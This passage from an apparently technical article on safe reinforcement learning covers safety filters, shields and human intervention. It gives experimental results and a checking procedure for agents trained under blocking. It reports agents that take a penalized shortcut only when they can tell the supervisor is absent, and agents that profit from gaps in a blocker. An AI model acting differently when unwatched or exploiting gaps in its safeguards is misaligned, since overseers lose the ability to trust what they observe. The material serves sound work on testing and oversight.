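| SAC with the filter | 98.3% | 100% |
| Learning only from executed actions | 8.0% | 100% |
| The same, plus the filter's corrections near collisions | 0% | 7.0% |

Nothing in the first policy's training record would have revealed this. The robots also reached all their goals in the test with three robots. Gadipudi and colleagues blame the filter for giving many unsafe proposals the same harmless result (action aliasing), which led SAC to overvalue them. They also blame it for keeping the robots away from near-collisions, so the data contained no examples of how to get out of one.

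To train the policy in the last row, they placed robots in near-collisions in software, computed the filter's correction and had the policy learn to copy it. No robot had to come close to a collision during training. This works because the filter can calculate a good correction for any position, whereas HIRL's Blocker only judges whether an action is acceptable.

The 16-robot column matters as much as the other one. The policy with an 8% collision rate collided in every episode once the arena was crowded, so the 8% rate alone did not show that the policy was nearly ready.

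Penalties don't always prevent this dependence. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a game in which two snakes compete, some of them with a shield, a program that blocks risky actions. The shielded agents earned more during training. When all the agents then played without a shield, the one trained without a shield did best, even compared with agents that had lost 100 points for every blocked action. One suggested reason is that the shield acts early, so the agent is penalized for a move that might lead to a crash and never learns which move causes one.

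An engineer can avoid the problem by never removing the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) notes that the agent's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter stays on, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training and running an agent with the same filter does not reduce its long-run performance. But the proof assumes a filter that never lets the agent leave the safe states, and the Road Runner Blocker did not meet that condition.

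### Unassisted test periods

A high success rate with human help can hide how little a robot can do alone. Suppose a robot completes a task by itself 40% of the time, and its helpers rescue 90% of the remaining attempts. The assisted success rate is 94%. If the robot's unassisted success rate then falls to 20%, the assisted rate drops only to 92%.

UniIntervene++ (October 2026) uses unassisted periods to measure what the robot can do alone. The robot's own policy has control for a fixed number of steps, overriding the program that normally assigns control. Lin and colleagues compare the arm's movement with a demonstration. To pass, the arm must stay close enough to the demonstration's path and cover at least a set fraction of the distance the demonstration covered in the same number of steps. Movement in an irrelevant direction doesn't count. The robot also passes if it completes the task,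 and a person can end the period at any time.

The next period is longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the agent strays from the path or needs a safety stop. Any other failure only resets the count of passes.

After training, the robots succeeded in 269 of 300 test episodes (89.67%), compared with 251 of 300 (83.67%) for HIL-SERL, even though people had controlled them for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL. How much the unassisted periods contributed to the higher success rate is unknown.

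A pass covers only one stretch of the task, and a robot that found a good route of its own would fail for leaving the demonstrated path. Lin and colleagues don't count passes as successes, and they tested the policy separately during training.

Any test of this kind can mislead if the agent can tell when supervision is on. In a small grid game by Leike and colleagues, a supervisor was present in half of the episodes, and the agent could see which. A shortcut across a yellow square lost the agent 30 points if the supervisor was there and nothing otherwise. Both agents learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, as the rewards encouraged. The agent's input should therefore not show whether blocking is on. It can still include a signal about overrides, which helped the agent in the drone experiment by Conrad and colleagues, because that signal can show that an override has just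 happened without revealing whether one is possible.

### A checking procedure

Nobody has tested the following six checks as a complete procedure, but each draws on the experiments described so far. The checks that are safe and need few resources come first.

1. Count visits by region. Divide the screen or workspace into regions and record how often the agent enters each one, how often it attempts a blocked action there, and how many labels the trainer has given. No attempts in 10,000 visits is reassuring, but no attempts in 12 visits means very little. In Space Invaders, one region per barrier would have been enough to expose the gap.

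2. Track attempted blocked actions for as long as learning continues, since the Pong agent relapsed after it had mastered the game. Attempts came only about once in 83 episodes, so a count reacts slowly. A quicker check is to save some dangerous screens, run every new version of the network on them and record the probability of the forbidden action. A jump to 0.3 would show up immediately.

3. Have a second person relabel a sample without seeing the first person's labels. A random sample is nearly useless here, because 500 random frames of Pong would include about three attempted catastrophes. The sample should contain all the blocked actions, the frames where the Blocker disagrees with the label, and frames from rarely visited regions. Two people can still share a mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement.

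4. Start episodes in neglected places, with blocking still on, and count the attempts there. Saunders and colleagues used varied starts to collect missing labels, and the same starts can test a finished policy. Some should be just short of an accident, and some should be more crowded than anything in training.

5. Run the agent without blocking in simulation. Use the exact version that will go into service, let it choose actions the way it will there, and leave learning on if it will stay on. In the snake experiment, the researchers played 1,000 games without a shield after every 10,000 steps of training. Count accidents rather than relying on the score: in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a shield reached a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. If $n$ episodes pass without an accident, the true rate could still be about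 $3/n$ (at 95% confidence), so showing that accidents happen less than once in 10,000 episodes takes about 30,000 clean ones.

6. Reduce supervision by stages, and go back a stage when attempts rise. The rule from UniIntervene++ can set the pace, with longer unsupervised periods after several passes and shorter ones after a failure.

The last step has some experimental support. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, trained agents on six grid tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. After 1,000 episodes, they either switched the shield off at once or applied it with a probability that shrank gradually to zero. These are the average numbers of safety violations in their 5,000-episode experiments:

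| Shield | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Kept on | 0 | 0 |

The gradual method lets the agent occasionally make an unsafe move and learn from the lost reward, while the shield still stops most other unsafe moves. It also gave these agents more time under the shield, which may explain part of the difference. If each violation is a real catastrophe, even 27 are unacceptable, so gradual withdrawal should be done only in simulation. On the real machine, the person can watch less and less, but the Blocker should stay, as it does in HIRL.

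Most warning signs have more than one possible cause, so the table gives the likeliest one and a check that would confirm it:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No attempted catastrophes in one region | The agent hardly ever goes there | Compare visit counts, then start episodes there |
| Attempts return after a long quiet period | Forgetting | Freeze learning and see whether attempts fall |
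| Many blocks and no accidents, even late in training | The agent relies on the Blocker | Look for a penalty in the stored transitions, then run without blocking in simulation |
| Catastrophes and score rise together | The agent profits from a gap in the Blocker | Watch recordings of those episodes, then test the Blocker with an agent trained to seek catastrophes |
| The Blocker often disagrees with the labels | Labelling mistakes or an unclear rule | Have a second person label the same frames |
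| High success while helpers do much of the steering | The helpers are completing the task | Test the policy alone from the same starting positions |
| Safe in the training setting, but not in a busier one | The data contain too few near-accidents | Start simulated episodes just short of an accident |
| Behaviour changes when the supervisor is away | The agent can tell whether supervision is on | Hide the signal and repeat the same episodes |
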